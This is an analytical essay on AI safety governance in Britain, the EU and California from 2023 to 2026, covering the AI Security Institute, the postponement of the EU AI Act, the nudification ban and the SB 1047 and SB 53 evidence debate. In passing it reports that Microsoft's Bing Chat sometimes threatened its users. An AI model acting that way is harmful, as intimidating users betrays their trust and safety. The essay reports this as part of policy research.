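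Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the summit alongside early work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD. It draws on "responsible innovation", an approach in which the public helps decide what a technology is for as well as how to limit its dangers. By that standard the summit was narrow, because governments had decided in advance that it would be about the risks of frontier models. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* similarly argues that testing before release took up much of the attention at Bletchley, at the expense of who controls the technology and sets its direction. Cheung's earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), warned against regulating in the name of "the public" without saying who that is. Cheung also thought that more mundane harms, such as damage to journalism and film-making, deserved attention.

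The narrow choice of topic has a good defence. *Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. But this doesn't answer the complaint about participation, because a government can include trade unions in a discussion about extinction.

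### What the institute became

Supporters of the summit reply that it left Britain with a lasting ability to gather evidence. In June 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords praised the institute "which we set up and the current Government have retained" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also cited Matt Clifford, an adviser to both Sunak and Keir Starmer, who considers it world-leading. Both have reason to be proud of the institute, so the view of a cross-party committee of MPs is stronger evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is highly critical of British AI policy but describes the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise.

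The institute has survived changes of emphasis under three prime ministers. In February 2025 Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus points out that in 2023 the institute had pledged to study bias and misinformation. Critics who feared a narrow agenda were partly right, but the institute has kept its core work of testing new models, including their ability to attack computer networks. In October 2026 the AI minister said it had more than a hundred technical staff (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

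The summits changed much more. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to safety commitments. The 2025 meeting in Paris focused on "action" and economic opportunity, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign its final statement. Influence Online's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes the theme of the 2026 meeting in New Delhi as "impact" and who can benefit from AI. A different host country sets the priorities each year, while an institute with staff and a budget can continue the same work.

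The institute's main weakness is legal, because it depends on companies' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to models before release or that companies will disclose incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

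### The bill that has not come

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Ministers then planned a modest bill that would have made the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and given the institute independence from its parent department. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised the bill within that parliamentary session, according to Tech Monitor. He later told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cited that warning and noted that no bill had appeared a year into Labour's government.

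Some supporters of a bill had advised against hurrying. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that existing frontier models posed limited cyber, biological and national-security risks, and thought a first law should mainly help the government learn about future models. It also opposed making the AI Safety Institute a regulator, because the institute could then lose the trust of the companies whose models it tests. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a parliamentarian's article in PoliticsHome, called for the institute to have regulatory powers and complained that ministers wouldn't even name a date for a consultation. A compromise would be to give the institute a legal right to examine models and leave enforcement to another body.

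Kraus describes the delay as part of a wider retreat from AI safety among democracies. The suggested causes are the Trump administration's hostility to regulation, competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing commercial success of AI. None of these is evidence that the risks had shrunk, and Ritchie argues that they had grown. In 2024 the case for a bill rested largely on what future models might do, but by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

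The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 again left out an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). A week later, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, listed existing rules on the use of AI, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the institute's work. None of these requires a developer to hand over a model for testing.

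Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In September his government declined to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still considering narrower measures on national-security risks. Narayan then claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but the training is not banned. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train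 abroad and sell in Britain, which include most of the leading ones. On 12 October he was more open to legislation, saying that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any legal power to access models or halt a release.

Burnham's warning on 30 November was stronger than anything Sunak had said. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him saying that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point" because AI may soon be able to improve itself without human control. He relied on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could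 outgrow people's capacity to control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The best evidence that the summit achieved something is that by 2026 a British prime minister could get such a judgement from public employees who test the models, whereas in 2023 he had to rely largely on outsiders.

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government had also just budgeted £500 million for work including cyber defence and testing frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he admitted the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He promised a cybersecurity bill but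 announced none on frontier AI. Sunak had put off legislation until the government understood the technology better, without saying how much understanding would be enough. Three years later, the institute still has no legal right to see models before release.

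## The European Union's AI Act, expanded and then postponed

When ChatGPT appeared, the European Union had been negotiating its AI Act for a year and a half. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and left most others nearly unregulated. A chatbot that can write a poem, screen job applicants or draft malware has no single use to classify. In an article for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Helberger and Diakopoulos identified two features of such systems that the draft had not allowed for. Developers don't build them for a specific context, and anyone who can write a sentence can use them, so they spread more widely than earlier AI did.

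### Rules for models as well as uses

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dealt with general-purpose AI before Parliament did. Under the Council's position of 6 December 2022, a general-purpose system that "may" serve a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and the Commission could adapt those requirements. Parliament's position of June 2023 added a separate category, the "foundation model", with duties for its developer.

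*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes both changes to the "ChatGPT frenzy", but that can't explain the Council's change. ChatGPT had been public for only six days when the Council adopted its position, and Council drafts had covered general-purpose AI since late 2021. The explanation is much more plausible for Parliament. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. In April 2023 a dozen members of Parliament working on the bill also replied publicly to the pause letter, disagreeing with its more alarmist statements but promising rules for very powerful AI.

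The effective deadline for these rules was the European election of June 2024, after which a new Parliament might have reopened the whole bill. Legislators did not tie the rules to a date by which they expected harm. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholars, fears that the three governments would still block the law lasted until national representatives approved the text on 2 February 2024.

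*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) defended the compromise, arguing that regulation with loopholes was better than no agreement. This is a reasonable argument for speed if legislators can easily close the loopholes later. The EU did amend the Act within two years of its entry into force, but mainly to postpone duties.

The final law puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers often approximate this number as

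training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly twice the threshold, so the law draws its line close to the one that the pause letter left undefined.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models in either group must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, before the duties for high-risk AI systems that the Commission had proposed in 2021.

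The computation test is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of computation used to train a model, not the danger the model poses. The legal definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, regardless of when they would occur. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns uncertainty about such risks into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. That flexibility let people who feared catastrophe and people who feared disinformation vote for the same article, and it leaves a regulator to decide later what the article requires. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* says AI safety debates influenced the "Safety and Security" chapter of the code of practice for these models, and warns that traditional risk assessment may give regulators false confidence.

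### What happened to the language of risk

Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied how European discussion of AI risk shifted around ChatGPT's rise and the introduction of the AI Act. Their corpus contained 432 news articles and 374 other policy-related documents from 2021 to 2023, according to Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*. They combined computer analysis of the language with qualitative content analysis, in which researchers interpret the texts themselves. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education about AI, and the effects of risks that occur at scale, but not on the extinction risk that dominated the open letters of 2023.

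Kajava's doctoral thesis draws on this study and on other material from 2020 to 2024. It scans large collections of text using natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether a passage supports a given statement. According to Aalto University's *Public defence in Computer Science, M.A. Kaisla Kajava*, the thesis concludes that ChatGPT's release shifted discussion "from anticipation to immediacy" and sped up the framing of AI regulation as a matter of security.

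Goldmann and Plümer reached a different result for the European Parliament. They studied parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the main narratives about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT was released. Members of Parliament continued to describe AI as governable and to call for coordinated regulation. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the study for a German internet research centre.

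The two findings are compatible. News articles make up more than half of Kajava and her co-authors' corpus, and journalists respond to events faster than committees do. The studies also measured different things, since a politician can start to treat a risk as present without changing their account of who should deal with it. Together the findings suggest that Parliament wanted to regulate AI before ChatGPT and that ChatGPT mainly changed what Parliament chose to regulate, which fits the order in which the rules developed.

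A third study, *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), used software that groups texts by topic to compare EU documents from before and after the Act. Emphasis on risk stayed constant, but the focus shifted from ethical aspirations to enforcement, with less coverage of the environment and the future of work. Much of this shift may reflect the kind of document, since the earlier ones were largely non-binding ethics guidelines and the later ones were a law and its guidance.

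None of the three studies can show that a change of language altered a particular article of the Act. *Justifying AI Regulation* (Kajava, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 128 responses to the 2021 draft, found that companies, academics, campaigners and public bodies used similar justifications for different ends, which helps explain why language alone is a poor guide to policy.

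### A claim of urgency for delay

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. The AI Act itself took three years and three months to go from proposal to entry into force.

The amendment postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, days before they were due to begin. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. In the final vote, Parliament approved the amendment by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

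Supporters of the delay had two arguments for acting before August, one with better evidence than the other. The better-supported argument was that the technical standards, which show a company how to satisfy a broad legal requirement, were late. Anyone could check this. At the end of 2024, Euronews had already reported a Dutch watchdog's warning that time was running out to finish them. The watchdog wanted the work to go faster, but some 19 months later supporters of the delay were using the unfinished standards as a reason to postpone the law.

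The other argument was about competitiveness. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the amendment as part of an agenda to boost Europe's economy. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead the bill through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies would be built in Europe and stay there. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation says that the delays in preparation made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a good reason to expect some cost to European companies, but it doesn't show how much 16 extra months would help them compete with American or Chinese rivals.

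Kokalari's pause resembled the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, since both were meant to give institutions time to prepare. It was easier to obtain because legislators could grant it themselves. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were ready, and no later than the current dates. Members of Parliament insisted on fixed dates to make the rules predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (March 2026). Companies now know when the duties start, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same emergency in autumn 2027.

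The amendment delayed only part of the Act, so "pause button" exaggerates its effect. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to treat it as a broad pause. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act, and chatbots had to start telling users they were not human, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. The postponed rules were mostly the Act's original ones, on uses such as hiring, and the rules that legislators had added in the rush of 2023 stayed in force.

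The amendment weakened a requirement that had been in force since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they need only take measures to support such knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explanatory site, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

### The reply from civil society

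In November 2025, before the Commission's wider package of digital amendments was official, more than 100 civil society organisations opposed it as a historic rollback of digital rights. *Risk without borders*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, challenges the claim that competition requires fewer rules, arguing that extreme competitive pressure makes safeguards against catastrophic risks more important. It also notes that decision-makers have turned towards competitiveness while academics and civil society remain focused on trust and safety.

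Some critics think the problem goes beyond one amendment. Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, contrasts hype with lawmaking, which follows formal procedures because building democratic consensus takes time. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, trace the influence of the technology industry's worldview on EU policy back to 2019. In their view, the Omnibus continues that influence, and the original Act was not a defeat for the industry.

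The delay also leaves people judged by AI systems without protections that legislators had promised them for 16 more months. The postponed duties cover AI in education, employment, policing, border control and access to essential services. Supporters of the delay can fairly reply that a duty gives little protection when nobody knows how to comply with it. But some duties depend less on technical standards than others. Legislators could have kept the August date for simpler ones, such as registering systems and keeping records, and postponed the rest.

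### The ban on nudification apps

The same amendment bans AI "nudifier" apps, one of the fastest prohibitions to be adopted in EU technology law. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban to the global outrage that followed. The Commission's proposal had not included a ban, but Parliament called for one in March and the Council agreed in May. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

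| Part of the AI Act | First formal proposal | Start | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | June 2023 (Parliament's first version) | August 2025 | About 2 years |
| Nudification ban | March 2026 | December 2026 | About 9 months |

The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators wrote in the preamble that the spread of such apps had created "an urgent need" for a ban.

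The evidence behind this claim was unusually strong because it did not depend on a forecast. The victims were identifiable, the images existed, and every month of delay would add more of them. This could suggest that legislators move quickly when harm is already documented.

Two comparisons count against that conclusion, because in both cases documented harm was not enough to bring quick action. The harm was already known before 2026. An app called DeepNude had drawn worldwide attention in 2019, two years before the Commission's draft, yet the Act of 2024 only required people to label deepfakes. The amendment also postponed rules against other documented harms. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Act's duties for high-risk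 uses, which include decisions about public benefits, now start in December 2027.

The ban's narrow scope probably helped. It excludes cartoons, consensual images and medical uses, and developers may still build models with the underlying ability. A company whose general-purpose model could produce banned images complies if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters that reflect current practice, and it doesn't have to wait for a European standard. Hiring software is much harder to regulate because it has legitimate uses and legislators must specify what makes it fair.

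Opposition was also weak because few companies wanted to defend nudification in public, whereas employers and software firms could openly complain about the cost of the high-risk rules. The vote of 423 to 57 doesn't measure this opposition, because members voted on the whole amendment.

Timing may have mattered as much as either. When the Grok scandal broke, a bill to amend the AI Act was already before Parliament, and its supporters needed it to pass by August. A separate bill would have had to start from the beginning. The ban may also have made the delay easier to accept. Michael McNamara, who led the bill for Parliament's civil liberties committee, was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban", while Kokalari emphasised the relief for business. Each side had something to show its supporters, but the evidence that they struck a bargain is circumstantial.

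Most likely, the scandal put the ban on the agenda, and the ban passed quickly because its scope was narrow and the bill was already under way. Enforcement has been slower. A week before the ban applied, 81 members of Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

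### Why shared alarm produced different laws

The EU, the United States and China all described AI safety as a pressing concern after 2023, but their rules have little in common. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, connect this to securitization. They argue that once governments accept AI as a threat, each recasts it as something its existing institutions can manage. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

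To test this, they collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 terms along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. It scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain a term, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. The researchers then built networks from the pairs and measured which terms had the most connections and which were connected to other well-connected terms.

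| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with most connections | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Terms with most influential connections | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling, content |
| Closest term to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

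The European result is solid, since "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety", as one would expect in a law modelled on product regulation. The American result is very weak. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, and a single use of a word is counted in 15 overlapping windows, so the finding that Americans understand safety as robustness seems to rest on one sentence. "Finance", said to be central to American governance, occurs six times in the whole American collection, and a few lists of economic sectors could have produced that result.

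Guo and Zhang also assume shared urgency rather than measure it. Their networks show what official texts associate with safety, but not whether the three governments were equally alarmed or whether alarm led to the laws. The researchers acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

The conclusion that the three systems govern fundamentally different things, and that technical adjustment cannot align them, is too strong. China has required watermarks on AI-generated content since 2023, and the EU's requirement for machine-readable marks now covers both new and existing systems, so regulators with very different reasons can ask a developer for much the same thing.

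The history of the AI Act supports the narrower claim, that existing institutions shape the response, better than the word counts do. The Commission drafted the Act as a product-safety law in 2021, two years before the alarm over ChatGPT. Legislators responded to that alarm by adding articles on general-purpose models to the existing bill.

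## California's two bills and the dispute over evidence

Many of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a state law there can bind them without any action by Congress. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced such a bill, Senate Bill 1047, in February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a summary by Bustamante for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which kept many of the earlier bill's disclosure rules and dropped most of its restrictions. Between the veto and the signing, the debate was largely about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

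### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The operations threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the bill's threshold, so the bill covered few, if any, publicly available models in 2024.

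Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The strictest rule would have forbidden a developer to release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

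Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. A violation that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

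The bill's text gives no date for the harm and refers only to what "future development" of AI might make possible. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign document, the bill's supporters accepted that existing models lacked the dangerous abilities but argued that models might gain them within a couple of years. Their claim of urgency was coherent, because most of the bill's duties would have applied within months and the audits within about fifteen months. But the evidence for that timeline was a forecast, and opponents attacked it on those grounds.

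### The letters and the veto

According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Google, the open-source developer Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August and led a joint letter to Newsom on 15 August.

In a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren complained that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill was meant to prevent, whereas discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already hurting people. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition led by a technology trade group, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical". This complaint is weaker than it looks, because hardly any model was large enough for the bill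 to cover, so nobody could have had a record of the harm such models had done.

Lofgren also pointed out, more persuasively, that the standard tests a developer would need to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm did not exist. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules for much the same reason. Wiener's side could answer that the bill required "reasonable care", a standard courts apply to many activities that have no official test. Still, a company deciding whether it could lawfully release a model would have had little guidance.

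She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare businesses away from openly available models, because a developer could turn off the system they depended on. The bill as passed applied the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this requirement among several provisions that opponents misdescribed. Mozilla's worry about liability had more basis in the text, because a developer's duties extended to copies that others had cheaply modified.

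In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered too few models and too many uses. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model's "most basic functions". Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and denied that it lacked empirical support. Newsom's warning about smaller models was also a forecast, and he cited no evidence for it.

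The governor's position on evidence was more moderate than Lofgren's, which, taken literally, required proof of the harm itself. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he found that "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a forecast based on measurement, was missing. Researchers can produce such a forecast by testing successive models before anyone is hurt.

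### The argument for waiting

Several researchers and investors made the general case for evidence-based AI policy around the time of the veto. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the main statements and then argues against them.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. For example, a law that stops chatbots from giving out a poison recipe would not prevent a poisoning if the poisoner could find the same recipe in a library. SB 1047 already contained part of this test, since it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The idea of marginal risk is sound, even though Casado's firm invests in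 AI companies and its co-founder Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for the veto.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the forecasts themselves. In their book *AI Snake Oil* they wrote of the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so one expert's 5% is as hard to check as another's 0.05%. The objection matters because any calculation of whether to wait depends heavily on that probability. But it applies equally to low estimates, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess.

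The most careful version came from Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. This leaves room for less committal policy based on weaker evidence. The group proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan for which policy to use in which circumstances. Casper and his co-authors find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could tell when a government had reached them. Decisions that depend on the milestones could therefore be postponed indefinitely.

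### Why the evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues first reply that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so researchers could not learn from it. A government that waits for evidence therefore depends partly on companies to volunteer information that could lead to their own regulation.

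Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the model will still associate groups with different traits in subtler ways that are harder to find. One study that the paper cites found that many standard tests of a model's safety mostly measured its general ability. A good safety record may also be weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings.

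These points are persuasive reasons to distrust an absence of evidence, but they don't show whether the risks are larger or smaller than the published evidence suggests. Selective disclosure probably hides dangers, but companies also have commercial reasons to advertise how powerful their models are, and safety researchers have reasons to publish alarming results.

The paper distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors concede that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registering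 models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute.

The distinction also weakens Newsom's objection to thresholds based on computation. A badly placed threshold can keep a harmless product off the market if it triggers a ban, but it creates only some unnecessary paperwork if all it requires is a form.

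Process rules can harm companies more than that suggests. The paper notes that lawyers advise firms against writing dangers down, because an opponent can use the documents in court. It argues that courts should have those documents and counts the resulting pressure on companies as a benefit, though a company may reasonably see it as a burden. But this disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of known risks, and has little to do with whether the evidence is good enough.

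SB 1047 combined substantive and process rules. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, while the requirements for published protocols, audits and incident reports were mostly process rules. By the paper's reasoning, Lofgren and Newsom had a respectable case against the ban in 2024 but a poor one against the reports. The veto blocked the whole bill, since a California governor can't strike individual clauses from an ordinary bill.

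### Tobacco, fossil fuels and swine flu

Casper and his co-authors also argue from history, asking readers to guess who said each of three similar-sounding quotations demanding more evidence before action. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren's side in 2024, and one from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did encourage doubt to delay regulation, and a retired head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

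The resemblance shows that people who are wrong can use these words, but the comparison leaves out people who use them and are right. Tobacco is also an awkward parallel because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer. That conclusion came from studies of large numbers of smokers who had died, and in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence linking AI to mass casualties. The better precedent in the paper is the early work on global warming and the ozone layer, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it and then looked for it.

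A fair test needs at least one false alarm. Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population before winter, and Congress provided $135 million. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

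The officials were right that waiting until the virus had spread would be too late to start making a vaccine, because production takes months. Their mistake was to treat making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. Russell Alexander, a government scientific adviser, had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a sign of the virus elsewhere. That would still have required most of the spending but would have avoided nearly all of the injuries.

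So the swine flu case weakens the paper's historical argument but supports its proposal. Preparing and watching for the virus cost little, and officials could defend both when little was known, whereas vaccinating 40 million people required stronger evidence. Neither this false alarm nor the warnings about tobacco and climate change shows how common false alarms are. Measuring that would require a list of urgent warnings rather than a list of disasters.

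The paper's argument about conflicts of interest is stronger, up to a point. The evidence-based policy article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI businesses, and it should have. The five included a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several start-ups. An update in October 2024 said only that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Yet one of the five, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, went on to lead the work that gave California its case for acting before harm occurs.

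### The expert report of 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and two other academic leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their group published nine months later, took no position on any bill but set out what California should count as evidence. It included "not only observed harms" but also modelling, simulations, historical comparison and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The group's reason was that AI lacks the scientific foundations that let medicine rely on controlled trials.

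Bommasani had also been the lead author of the article that Casper and his colleagues criticised. On this point the two sides now largely agreed. Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies would publish how they manage risk and outsiders would be able to check. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models, and creating a system for reporting harm after release. They also argued that early choices are hard to undo, citing the early design of the internet, though the same can be true of a bad early rule.

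Senator Scott Wiener could now draw on a report that the governor had commissioned. In July 2025 he rebuilt SB 53 around its recommendations, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee shows that the bill still required audits that year, but the final law does not.

### What changed between the bills

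The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047 but drops the training-cost test, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, build a shutdown capability, write a safety protocol | None |
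| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
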